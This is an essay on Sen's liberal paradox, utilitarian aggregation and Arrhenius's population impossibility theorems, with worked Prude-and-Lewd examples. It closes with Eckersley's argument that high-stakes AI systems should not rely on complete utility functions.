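Prude's dominant action, the one that is better whatever the other person does, is not to read the book. It gives Prude 1 instead of 0 if Lewd reads and 3 instead of 2 if Lewd doesn't. Lewd's dominant action is to read, which gives Lewd 3 instead of 2 if Prude reads and 1 instead of 0 if Prude doesn't. When both take their dominant actions, only Lewd reads and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if only Prude read.

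This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The economist Ben Fine recognized this in Sen's example in 1975. Unlike the people choosing shirts, who guessed wrong, Prude and Lewd would each act the same way even if they knew exactly what the other would do.

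Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believed that Sen's paradox persists "under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights", so they did not present game forms as a solution to it.

The paradox persists even when people agree on which rights to have. Suzumura imagined two people who must settle on a system of rights covering religion and a book. In one system, each chooses their own religion and whether to read the book. In the other, society picks a single religion for both, and they choose only whether to read. The first person cares only about outcomes, and most wants to be a Buddhist while the second is a Christian. The second cares above all that people choose their own religion. Both prefer the freer system, the first for its result and the second on principle. Under that system, the first becomes a Buddhist and the second a Christian. But their preferences about the book match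 Lewd's and Prude's, so the first person reads it and the second doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse.

### When rights permit efficient outcomes

An outcome is efficient if no available alternative is better for everyone. Suppose two people each control one yes-or-no matter and every combination of their actions leads to a different state. Unrestricted domain allows preferences like those in the table, so no such arrangement is efficient at every preference profile.

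Other arrangements may do better, depending on which actions they permit and how people play. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) gives conditions for a conflict between rights and efficiency under several notions of equilibrium, and distinguishes different senses in which the two can conflict. For example, suppose two friends both want their shirts to match and both prefer white. Both wearing white is an equilibrium, and it is efficient. Both wearing blue is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to switch alone and break the match, even though both would be happier if they both wore white. Their rights therefore permit an efficient outcome but don't guarantee it.

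Adding an action can put Prude and Lewd in the same position. Suppose each can sign an enforceable agreement that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not, which takes effect only if both sign. If one signs, the other gets 2 by signing and at most 1 by refusing, so both signing is an equilibrium. Neither signing is also an equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing.

In *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (2008), Suzumura and Yoshihara considered how a society might choose among game forms. They identified conditions under which a democratic procedure can select a game form that is liberal and efficient and has a Nash equilibrium, whatever preferences over outcomes people turn out to have. No social choice rule can satisfy both Sen's liberalism condition and the Pareto principle for every set of preferences. Whether the result is reassuring depends on what "liberal"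 requires of the game form, and on whether people would reach the efficient equilibrium if there were other equilibria.

Limiting the harm people may do to each other is another way to reach efficiency. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2022), Hargreaves Heap and Ismail start from one outcome as a reference point. People take turns, and on each turn a person may change their own action, stay at the current outcome, or pass. An outcome takes effect when two people choose to stay at it, but no one may choose to stay at an outcome that leaves someone else worse off than at the reference point. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail proved that if people look ahead, the result is always efficient.

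In the example about the novel, suppose that at first only Lewd reads and each gets 1. Prude then picks up the book, which reduces Prude's payoff to 0. Lewd would prefer to stop there, but that would leave Prude worse off than at the start. Instead, Lewd puts the book down. Each then gets 2, and both are willing to stay at that outcome.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting point, however. If nobody is reading at the start, Prude has 3 and Lewd has 0. Any change would lower Prude's number, so Lewd is not permitted to settle on an outcome in which Lewd reads. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail deliberately count psychological losses as harm, so Prude's disapproval is enough to keep the book unread. This is efficient, but it brings back the liberalism Sen called an "empty box", under which people are free to act only when nobody else objects.

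### Liberty for people who cannot act

In *Minimal Liberty* (1992), Sen replied that outcomes still matter to liberty, because people can have a claim to protection even when they cannot act. One of his earlier examples was a Hindu's right to cremation with Hindu rites. A dead person cannot arrange this, but a society that buried them against their wishes would fail to respect a decision that was theirs to make.

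Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accepted the funeral example and answered that an agent can act for the dead person and choose what that person would have chosen. The game form can then represent the right, but to judge whether the agent has acted properly, we have to compare the funeral with what the dead person wanted. Sen had described rights in the same way, by comparing an outcome with a preference.

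Sen also pursued the question of how society decides what to permit, which the three authors had raised and set aside. Consider a right not to breathe other people's smoke. The law could forbid smoking when someone objects, or whenever anyone else is in the room. The first rule protects a confident adult, but it does little for a sleeping baby or an employee who is afraid of the boss. To choose between the rules, we need to ask who will end up breathing smoke, so the reasons for the law concern outcomes even though the law itself may consist of permitted actions.

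This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that liberty is only the freedom to act, since actions alone can't capture the cremation case. It is a weaker defense of decisiveness in the shirt example, where both people could act and did. Person 1 disliked the outcome because they wanted to match someone whose choice they couldn't predict, and few people think that anyone has a right to match. Sen himself had observed that eating vegetarian food because you chose it is different from eating it because someone gave you nothing else, and outcomes alone can't capture that difference.

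### Freedom that does not depend on goodwill

Republicans in Philip Pettit's sense would disagree with Pattanaik and Xu about the wife who prefers to stay at home. They would say she is unfree if her husband can punish her at will for going out, even if she never wants to go. In their view, she would be unfree even if he had no wish to punish her, because she would still depend on his kindness.

Christian List derived a version of Sen's paradox for this kind of freedom in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004). He also argued that republicans have fewer ways to escape the paradox, because they can't easily avoid it by restricting the domain.

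The reason is that republicans want freedom to withstand changes in other people's attitudes. A liberal might be content to learn that Prude and Lewd each care more about their own reading than about the other's, since the paradox doesn't arise between two such people. A republican would consider this only good luck and want Lewd's freedom to read to survive a change in Prude's attitude, so that freedom must also hold at the preference profiles that produce the paradox. Sen's hope that people will come to respect each other's choices faces the same difficulty. Such respect may make interference rare, but a republican wants people to be secure even against neighbours who lose it.

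### Disputes about logic and disputes about liberty

Little of this disagreement is about logic, since Sen's critics accept his proof and anyone can check that a free choice of shirt may violate decisiveness, or that two dominant actions may lead to an outcome both people reject. But moving to game forms changes the kind of problem. Under Sen's conditions, some preference profiles leave society with no state it is permitted to choose. A game form always produces a state, and the worst that can happen is that everyone prefers another one. Predicting when that will happen requires a theory of how people behave, which Sen's proof doesn't need.

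Whether the inefficiency matters depends on what we think unanimity is for. Nozick could say that Prude and Lewd have used their rights and nothing has gone wrong. An economist who regards efficiency as a minimum standard for any institution will look at the same table and see a failure.

The argument over decisiveness is mostly about what liberty means, but it arises partly because people expect one description to fit every right. The right to choose a shirt concerns what you may do, while a warrant requirement restricts what the police may do. Rights to cremation and clean air depend on whether people get the result they wanted. Sen's condition describes the right to choose a shirt poorly, but it captures something about the right to be cremated that a list of permitted actions can include only by referring to the dead person's wishes.

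## What adding up utilities does to individual rights

Sen's conditions depend on how people rank social states, not on how strongly they feel about them. In *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that impossibility arises in social choice because rules use only ordinal preferences, and that a rule could avoid it by also using preference intensities that can be compared between people.

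Ng regarded liberalism as a partial solution for cases where the intensities of people's preferences are hard to know and compare. Nobody can measure how much each person in town cares about your sleeping position, but you probably care most, so leaving the decision to you is a sensible guess. If we could measure and compare intensities, we could replace the guess with a utility sum, which ranks social states by adding up numbers that stand for each person's utility.

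Ranking states by total utility works for every profile and never produces a cycle. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, because if everyone assigns one state a higher utility than another, that state has the higher total. But Sen's proof also covers rules that use cardinal utilities, so this ranking must violate minimal liberalism.

### Prude and Lewd with numbers

As before, nobody reads the novel in state n, Prude reads it in p, and Lewd reads it in l. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the rankings in Sen's example, with a more intense Lewd in the first and a calmer one in the second:

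| | n | p | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Intense Lewd | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum with intense Lewd | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Calm Lewd | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum with calm Lewd | 10 | 9 | 3 |

With the intense Lewd, p has the highest total, so Prude has to read the book despite having a right not to. Prude loses 6 points by reading it, but Lewd gains 10 when Prude does. The calm Lewd gains only 5, which is less than Prude loses, so n has the highest total. Nobody reads the book then, including Lewd, who has a right to read it.

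Adding up utilities overrides at least one person's right, whatever numbers we use to represent the two rankings. Both people give p a higher number than l, so p always has a higher total than l, and l can never come first. If p comes first, the sum overrides Prude's right, because Prude prefers n to p. If n comes first, it overrides Lewd's right, because Lewd prefers l to n. A tie between n and p overrides both rights. Giving one person's utilities more weight than the other's can change whether n or p comes first, but it can't put l first.

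Adding up utilities can override a right even when there is no unanimous preference to satisfy. Suppose Prude is away, so only n and l are possible. With the intense Lewd, n has 10 points and l has 6. Lewd is then not allowed to read the book, only because Prude dislikes the idea more than Lewd likes the book.

Lewd is decisive over l and n only if Lewd's preference prevails however strongly Prude objects, which requires giving Prude's utility a weight of zero. By the same reasoning, Prude is decisive over n and p only if Lewd's utility has a weight of zero. If both weights are zero, every state has the same total, so the sum doesn't reflect either person's preference. A utility sum therefore conflicts with minimal liberalism even without the Pareto condition.

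Adding up utilities protects private choices better than majority voting does. Suppose having pink walls is worth 100 points to you, and each neighbour who objects to them loses 1 point. If nobody else supports you, two objecting neighbours are enough to stop you under majority voting, but it takes more than 100 when utilities are added up. That would be enough protection in a small village but might not be in a city.

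### The choice of scale

The calm Lewd's utilities are half of the intense Lewd's. Without a common unit, both sets of utilities could describe the same person, and the choice of unit would determine whether Prude or Lewd loses a right.

One way to choose the unit is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst state to 1 for their best, and then adds up everyone's utilities. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed a set of conditions that only this rule satisfies, according to *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020). *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) relates it to range voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest total wins.

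After rescaling, both versions of Lewd have 1 for p, 0.6 for l and 0 for n. Prude has 1 for n, 0.4 for p and 0 for l. The totals are 1.4 for p, 1 for n and 0.6 for l. Relative utilitarianism ranks the states p, n, l for any utilities that fit the rankings, because p always totals more than 1, n exactly 1 and l less than 1. This order goes against both rights. The rule that gave two points for a first place and one for a second produced the same order.

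Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other states are possible. Suppose the town could destroy Lewd's entire library. On the original scales, Lewd gives this −10 and Prude, who finds it excessive, gives it 5. The intense Lewd's utilities now run from −10 to 10, so after rescaling p has 1, l has 0.8 and n has 0.5. Prude's don't change. The new totals are 1.5 for n, 1.4 for p, 0.8 for l and 0.5 for destroying the library. Adding an option that Lewd hates moves n into first place, so Lewd loses the right to read the book and Prude no longer has to read it.

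### Ng's diagnosis

Ng recognized that adding up utilities can override a person's private choice. In *Beyond Pareto Optimality* (1982), he argued that Sen's theorem results from letting a person's mild preference about their own sleeping position prevail over other people's strong preferences about it.

He argued that the same thing happens with many principles besides liberalism. In his example, Jan and Kelvin have 10 units of petrol between them. Jan likes hot weather if she has the 7 units she needs to go swimming, and otherwise prefers cold weather even with less petrol. Kelvin likes cold weather if he has the 7 units he needs to go skiing, and otherwise prefers hot weather even with less petrol. There are four states:

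| State | Weather | Jan's petrol | Kelvin's petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hot | 7 | 3 |
| H2 | Hot | 5 | 5 |
| C1 | Cold | 3 | 7 |
| C2 | Cold | 5 | 5 |

Suppose that, for any given weather, society prefers an equal division of the petrol. Then H2 ranks above H1, and C2 above C1. But both people prefer C1 to H2, because Kelvin can ski and Jan no longer has to endure the heat without swimming. For similar reasons, both prefer H1 to C2. The result is a cycle like Sen's, with equality in place of liberty.

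Ng concluded that any rule that treats people alike but ignores the intensity of their preferences will conflict with the Pareto condition if it must cover a wide enough range of cases. He thought people who accept the Pareto condition could still keep principles of liberalism or equality, but would have to choose them by estimating whether the gains in utility outweigh the losses.

Jan and Kelvin's example shows that liberty is not the only value that conflicts with unanimity, but not that intensity should settle the conflict. Someone who cares about both liberty and equality could equally conclude that the Pareto condition is too strong.

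### What the numbers leave out

Sen argues that a person has a claim to decide a private matter because it is theirs, so more information about utility does not create a protected sphere. The utilities in the first table don't show whose reading is at stake. If Lewd gains 6 points, the total rises by 6 whether Lewd gets them by reading a book or by making Prude read one.

Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, made this part of a broader objection to utilitarianism. They described a moral principle as a requirement to leave certain information out of moral judgments. Utilitarianism judges actions only by the states they lead to, and it judges those states only by people's utilities, which leaves out everything else about the people. It then adds the utilities together, which leaves out who has which utility. Sen and Williams wrote that people then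 matter no more as individuals than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

Sen and Williams considered someone who, like Prude, cares more about what another person reads than about what they read themselves. They argued that the stronger desire is not morally more important, because only the weaker one concerns something the person has a right to decide.

A utilitarian could agree and count only some utilities. In the same book, the economist James Mirrlees suggested "ignoring some external effects" when someone could decide not to be unhappy about what another person reads. If we count only how each person feels about their own reading, then compared with n, the intense Lewd gains 6 points in l and Prude loses 6 in p, so the totals are 6 for l, 0 for n and −6 for p. This ranking respects both rights, as would the ranking from any other numbers that fit the preferences.

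But it violates the Pareto condition, because it ranks l above p although both people prefer p. The method also requires us to separate each person's feelings about their own affairs from those about other people's, which is hard when someone wants their walls to match the neighbour's. The rights now come from the decision about which feelings to count. Another contributor to the book, Peter Hammond, also revised utilities to take account of rights, and acknowledged that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences".

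Sen and Williams considered a compromise in which something matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters doesn't depend on how strongly they want it. Lewd's freedom to read could then outweigh Prude's much stronger objection. But they found it odd that if Lewd's interest in the book fell from a hundredth of a point to zero, the freedom to read it would suddenly go from very valuable to worthless.

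They also doubted that a freedom has to be wanted to be valuable. People under a severely oppressive government may lack the courage to want freedom, or may never have experienced it. In his Nobel lecture, Sen gave evidence that people's reports about their own lives can adapt to hardship. In a survey from Bengal in 1944, after the famine, hardly any widows said they were in "indifferent health", while widowers complained about it a great deal. The survey concerned health, not liberty, but the same adaptation could affect a utility sum. If people who have long lived without a right stop minding, the low utility they assign to it becomes a reason not to give it to them.

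### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. His theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries over social states by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. This assumption gives cardinal utilities a meaning. If Prude's utilities are 10 for n, 4 for p and 0 for l, then Prude is indifferent between p for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of n and a 60% chance of l.

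Harsanyi also assumed that society ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The second assumption means that social utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two states, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for those states, and social utility must also be halfway between its two values. Only a weighted sum behaves this way for every mixture. (Some proposals for the goals of AI systems use the same form.)

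The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), Ng explained that the weights become equal if we add a requirement to treat everyone alike, provided we can measure all utilities in a common unit. He had derived equal weights another way, starting from the fact that people can't notice very small differences. His main condition was that society should prefer a change if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. A barely noticeable improvement for half the population then outweighs unnoticeable losses for the rest, so the smallest difference a person can notice can serve as the common unit.

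Harsanyi's assumptions exclude Sen's rights, even though they seem modest. With any positive weights, p has a higher total than l, so society can't let Lewd read the book when it could have Prude read it. Someone who wants to protect Lewd's choice must reject one of the assumptions or stop using utilities that reflect everything people prefer.

### A liberalism that fits a utility sum

A weaker kind of liberalism is compatible with adding up utilities. Kensei Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studied groups whose members disagree about how likely events are. Suppose each plan for a town leads to one outcome if it rains tomorrow and another if it doesn't. Each person has a utility for every outcome and a penalty for every probability of rain. The penalty is zero for the probabilities they find most plausible and larger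 for less plausible ones.

A person considers plan f at least as good as plan g if, at every probability of rain, the expected utility of f plus the penalty for that probability is at least the expected utility of g. Probabilities the person finds far-fetched have large penalties, so they are unlikely to count against f. Sometimes neither plan passes this test against the other, and the person doesn't rank them. Society evaluates plans in the same way, with its own utilities and penalties.

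Nakamura assumed that each person has a strict preference between some two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. Plans that vary only along the line through those two outcomes don't affect anyone else's utility. His Liberalism condition says that if you consider one such plan at least as good as another, society must do so too. For example, if nobody else cares whether you wear a raincoat or a sun hat, society should adopt your preference, along with your beliefs about the weather.

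He combined this with a condition called Constant Pareto, which says that if everyone considers one outcome at least as good as another, and neither depends on the weather, society must agree. Nakamura proved that under any rule satisfying both conditions, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, again apart from a constant, with no negative weights. Society's penalty for each probability of rain is also at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by their weight. Otherwise, society could reject your choice of hat because of a chance of rain that you consider far-fetched.

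This liberalism is compatible with a utility sum because it applies only when everyone else is indifferent. Suppose Lewd gains 3 points from wearing red socks and Prude doesn't care what Lewd wears. The totals then differ only by Lewd's 3 points multiplied by Lewd's weight. As long as that weight is positive, Lewd's preference determines the ranking, however small the gain.

If Prude loses 4 points when Lewd wears red socks, Nakamura's condition no longer applies, and with equal weights the sum ranks the other socks higher. Sen's condition would still require Lewd's preference to prevail if these two outcomes were Lewd's protected pair. Prude's loss could be any size, so no sum that gives Prude's utility a positive weight can guarantee that Lewd's preference prevails.

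Nakamura's condition therefore has the same limit as the liberalism that Sen called an "empty box". It also follows from an ordinary unanimity requirement that includes indifference, because people who don't care about your hat consider your choice at least as good as the alternative. Nakamura's purpose, though, was to find out how much of that requirement was needed to derive the weighted sum when people disagree about probabilities.

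Nakamura's main result is an impossibility theorem. Society must have a penalty of zero for at least one probability of rain. Everyone with a positive weight must then have a penalty of zero for it too, so they must all find that probability most plausible. If you find a 50% chance of rain most plausible and your neighbour finds 51% most plausible, one of you must have a weight of zero. Earlier theorems had shown that disagreements about probabilities can lead to a dictatorship when people assign exact probabilities. Nakamura showed that the problem remains even when people can consider many probabilities somewhat plausible.

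A weight of zero makes society indifferent between your raincoat and your sun hat. This doesn't violate his Liberalism condition, which requires only that society consider your preferred option at least as good as the other. Sen's condition requires society to rank your preferred option strictly higher.

### Rights as means to welfare

Utilitarians can reply that rights matter because of their consequences. Ng supported most familiar rights, including free speech, because respecting them usually makes people's lives go better. He thought it could be wise to treat them as sacred in politics. But he denied that any right matters morally apart from its effects on welfare, by which he meant happiness.

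Ng argued that if we keep asking why a right matters, most people eventually give an answer about welfare. He also pointed out that we protect animals from being kicked because they feel pain, but don't protect chairs. Rights also conflict, and we need some way to decide between them. When a Melbourne radio station dismissed a broadcaster for racist remarks, its spokesman accepted free speech but said it had limits. Ng thought we could set those limits by considering the damage to welfare.

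These arguments show that welfare helps to explain many rights. The last argument explains why Lewd can have rights and a chair can't, but it is less helpful for the right to read a book. Prude's distress at Lewd's reading is also a loss of welfare, so the argument doesn't explain why Lewd should decide what Lewd reads.

Ng's focus on happiness instead of preferences changes which options can have the highest total. Suppose Prude disapproves of Lewd's reading the novel but soon forgets about it, while Lewd wants Prude to read it on principle but would be happier reading it. Prude's and Lewd's happiness might be 10 and 0 in n, 4 and 2 in p, and 8 and 6 in l. The totals are 10, 6 and 14, so l has the highest total and Lewd may read the book. The earlier argument that l can't win assumed that utilities represent preferences. When utilities measure happiness, l can win even though both people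 prefer p, but whether Lewd may read still depends on how much Prude minds.

Respecting rights consistently can also prevent harms left out of a calculation about one book. Ng recognized that people come to value rights for their own sake, so violations upset them, and that suspending one right can weaken respect for others. A society that let people read in peace might therefore be happier than one that weighed the neighbours' objections every time. This is a good utilitarian reason for a general rule against meddling, but it depends on how people react, so it is weakest where most people strongly approve of the meddling.

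Ng's most dramatic argument is about the right to make contracts. Suppose the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile, and everyone accepts. Humanity would die out in about a century. Ng concluded that we should not uphold a right to make this contract unless denying it would be even more disastrous. He added that anyone who makes an exception for disasters can't consistently regard the right as independent of welfare.

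That last step doesn't follow, because a right can matter for reasons other than welfare and still be outweighed when enough welfare is at stake. The Devil's offer therefore doesn't refute the view that several things can be good in themselves, which Ng rejected. Someone can believe that Lewd's freedom to read matters more than Prude's annoyance, however strong, and still agree to suspend that freedom to save humanity.

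## Impossible rankings of populations and the case against utility functions for AI

If everyone accepted the Devil's offer in Ng's example, the people now alive would each gain ten years and nobody would be born after them. To judge that outcome, we have to compare states in which different people exist. A population axiology ranks possible populations, which may differ in size and welfare, by how good they are.

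Adding up utilities is harder when different states contain different people, because the zero point of each person's scale then matters. If someone exists in only some of the states, adding 100 to all of their utilities favours those states, so we need a meaningful zero point. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, counts a life as neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with nothing good or bad in it, and as worth living if its welfare is higher.

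### The Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose 10 billion people each have an excellent life with 100 units of welfare, for a total of 1 trillion. In another possible future, 2 trillion people have 1 unit each, for a total of 2 trillion. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by their total welfare, so it ranks the larger population higher. However happy the 10 billion people are, a large enough population with 1 unit each will have a higher total.

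The philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, which Arrhenius states in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* as the claim that for any population with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone has very low positive welfare. People in the better population might have little to enjoy besides potatoes and Muzak.

Ranking populations by average welfare avoids this conclusion, but it can imply that adding happy people makes a population worse because they lower the average. Ng suggested a compromise that multiplies average welfare by a head count in which each extra person counts for less. Arrhenius tested it on a population of one person with 100 units of welfare, assuming that each person counts 90% as much as the one before. Adding two people with 1 unit each gives a value of about 92. Adding one person with −1 instead gives about 94, so the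 theory ranks creating one life not worth living above creating two lives worth living. Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion.

Critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. In an example from *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999), the amount is 10. Ten people with 5 units each then have a value of −50, which is worse than the −20 of one person with −10.

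### Four populations in a cycle

Arrhenius proved a series of theorems showing that every population axiology has some such defect. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley used two of them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), which he revised in 2019. The simpler one has four conditions:

- **Quality:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
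- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone in a population better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make it worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any group of equally well-off people, any lower level of welfare, and any level in between. For some larger number of people at the lower level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the level in between.
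- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is better if it is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), gives a proof three lines long. To put numbers on it, suppose that 1 million people with 100 units each are a population of the kind Quality describes, and that 100 million worse-off people are enough for Inequality Aversion:

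| Population | Who exists |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people with 100 units |
| B | 1 million people with 101 units and 100 million with 1 unit |
| C | 101 million people with 2 units |
| D | 101 million people with 3 units |

1. B is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition.
2. C is at least as good as B, by Inequality Aversion. A million people lose 99 units each, but 100 million gain 1.
3. D is better than C, by Egalitarian Dominance.
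4. A is at least as good as D, by Quality.

The first three steps together make D better than A, which contradicts the fourth. If 100 million people were not enough for step 2, some larger number would be, and the other steps would still work.

We could reject step 2 by claiming that no number of small gains at the bottom can make up for losing an excellent life. Thomas argues that this is hard to believe if a finite series of tiny losses, each worth about a gram of chocolate, leads from an excellent life to a drab one. None of those losses seems to mark a point where welfare suddenly becomes more important.

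Other people reject step 1, because B contains a great deal of inequality and A contains none. Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 does without Dominance Addition. Eckersley summarizes it as showing that every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions:

- **The Repugnant Conclusion**, as above.
- **The Sadistic Conclusion:** adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many happy ones.
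- **The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion:** for any population of two or more equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with less equality and lower total and average happiness.
- **Anti-Dominance:** a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- **Anti-Addition:** adding a group of worse-off people can be bad, while adding a larger and even worse-off group is better.
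- **Extreme Priority:** no number of excellent lives can compensate for one person's fall from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare.

In the 2019 workshop version of his paper, Eckersley restricted the Sadistic Conclusion to cases where the happy people we might add are almost as happy as the very happy people who already exist. With this restriction, critical-level utilitarianism avoids all six conclusions, since it favours adding people who are far above the critical level. It still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion as Arrhenius defined it. The slip is in the summary, not the theorem, and Eckersley's argument can rest on the simpler theorem instead.

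### From populations to AI systems

Designers of machine learning systems usually express a system's goal as a utility function, a reward function, a loss function or something similar. Such a function gives each outcome a number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. Arrhenius's theorems imply that any complete ranking of populations violates a strong ethical intuition. Eckersley therefore concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions "in the strict mathematical sense".

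His examples were autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, software that allocates doctors' time, and open-ended AI systems that act without their designers' input. He did not have self-driving cars in mind, since a car will almost never predict a choice between two disasters that it could not have avoided earlier. He thought the argument also applied to rule-bound bureaucracies, such as Britain's National Health Service, which values treatments by the quality-weighted years of life they save.

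Eckersley set Arrow's theorem aside because it assumes that we cannot compare preferences between people, a limit that may not apply to AI. Arrhenius observed in 1999 that comparing people's welfare is the standard way to avoid Arrow's impossibility, but that the population impossibility theorems apply once we can say that everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another.

The step from loss functions to rankings of populations is the weakest part of the argument. A program that predicts which patients will survive has a loss function that penalizes wrong predictions, but it doesn't rank possible futures. The argument does apply to systems that choose between outcomes by scoring them, but it assumes that the score depends only on the outcome. The AI researchers Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester replied that the theorems don't apply to utility functions that depend on the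 evaluator's mental state.

### Why learning values from people does not help

Eckersley agreed that the stakes are lower for present systems, but thought that the same tensions already affect small decisions, even if a hospital's software never has to choose between A and D. Asking people for feedback helps only partly, because they overlook ethical principles and can make a series of reasonable-looking decisions with a bad result. They may also be too reluctant to question what a decision-support tool recommends. Eckersley's view is plausible, but it doesn't show how often a small decision produces a full cycle. Arrhenius's theorems don't show this either, because they cover all logically possible populations, much as Sen's covers all profiles.

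Another response is to have a system learn its goals from people instead of having designers specify them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system infers what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. Eckersley replied that a learned utility function still ranks every pair of outcomes, so the theorems apply to it at every stage of training.

The people who train the system also have these conflicting intuitions. Suppose a supervisor compares the populations in the table two at a time, and prefers B to A, C to B, D to C, and A to D. A network that gives each population a score must contradict at least one of these answers, because the first three require D to score higher than A and the fourth requires the opposite. More answers from the same supervisor would only repeat the conflict. The learned scores will therefore be a compromise, though possibly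 a better one than a designer would write.

We could instead look for a good trade-off between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering. Suppose that one unit of average welfare counts as much as 10 billion units of total welfare. If everyone in a world of 10 billion people gains one unit, the average and the total contribute equally to the score. In a world of 10 trillion, the average contributes only a thousandth as much as the total, so the formula is nearly the same as total utilitarianism. Eckersley also considered more elaborate schemes, including an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote, but the theorems still apply to any scheme that produces a complete ranking.

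Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system now, when the question is so uncertain and there is so little political agreement about it. He preferred to make the system's objectives uncertain.

### Leaving comparisons open

One way to do this is to let the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, rather than calling one better or both equal. Eckersley thought this was sometimes the right way to interpret a human supervisor, who may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off. The resulting ranking is incomplete but still transitive.

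Eckersley proved that at least two links of the cycle must be left open. If only one were open, the other links would form a chain connecting the same two populations. By transitivity, that chain would rank them, so the link would not be open.

If a system leaves only A and D unranked, its rankings of A against B, B against C, and C against D together make D better than A, which violates Quality. If it leaves only A and B unranked, then C is at least as good as B, D is better than C, and A is at least as good as D. A is therefore better than B, which violates Dominance Addition. But the system can leave both pairs unranked by not ranking A against B, C or D, while still ranking D above C and C at least as high as B.

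A system could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings, giving, say, a 70% probability that one population is better than another. Eckersley's paper contains a lower bound for this case as well. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore be violated with probability 1/n or more, which is 25% for the four conditions above.

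A system that doesn't rank A and D does not fully satisfy Quality, which requires A to be at least as good as D. Neither Thomas's proof nor Arrhenius's 1999 theorem assumes a complete ranking, so incomplete rankings cannot satisfy all the conditions either. Eckersley's proposal works only if we think that failing to endorse an intuition is much less bad than contradicting it. That seems right for a cautious adviser, but less clearly right for a system that has to act.

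### Two open links for Prude and Lewd

Eckersley's paper doesn't apply this result to Sen's theorem, but the proof works for any cycle, including the one in the story of the novel. In that cycle, unanimity puts p (Prude reads) above l (Lewd reads), Lewd's right puts l above n (nobody reads), and Prude's right puts n above p.

Suppose society respects both rights and leaves only p and l unranked. Since l is above n and n is above p, transitivity puts l above p, against the unanimous preference. If society leaves only l and n unranked, the other two rankings put n above l, against Lewd's right. If it leaves only n and p unranked, the other two put p above n, against Prude's right. Society can therefore keep only one of the three rankings and must leave the other two pairs unranked.

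If the ranking keeps the unanimous preference, it rules out l but doesn't rank Prude reading the book against nobody reading it. If it keeps Lewd's right, it rules out n, and if it keeps Prude's, it rules out p. In every case, at least one person is no longer decisive, because leaving a pair unranked doesn't follow anyone's preference.

An undecided system might ask Lewd about l and n, and Prude about n and p. If it adopts both answers and the unanimous preference as its ranking, it ends up with the original cycle. If it lets each of them act, the outcome is l. In the population case, there may be nobody suitable to ask, because most of the people in D do not exist in A. It would be odd to let the million people in A decide alone whether 100 million others should exist.

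### What the two theorems have in common

Sen's theorem is about who decides between social states that all contain the same people. Arrhenius's theorems are about which population is better when the people can differ, and they don't involve anyone's right to decide. Sen's conditions link a social ranking to people's preferences, so the conflict appears only for some combinations of preferences and can disappear if Prude and Lewd stop caring what the other does. Arrhenius's conditions apply to a single ranking based on welfare. If people's attitudes towards each other changed, their lives might go better or worse, but the four populations in the table would remain possible and would still need ranking.

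The theorems also use different information. Sen's uses ordinal rankings and no comparisons between people, whereas Arrhenius's conditions make no sense without such comparisons. Even Egalitarian Dominance, which resembles the Pareto condition, depends on them. It also applies when no one exists in both populations, so applying it requires comparing different people's lives.

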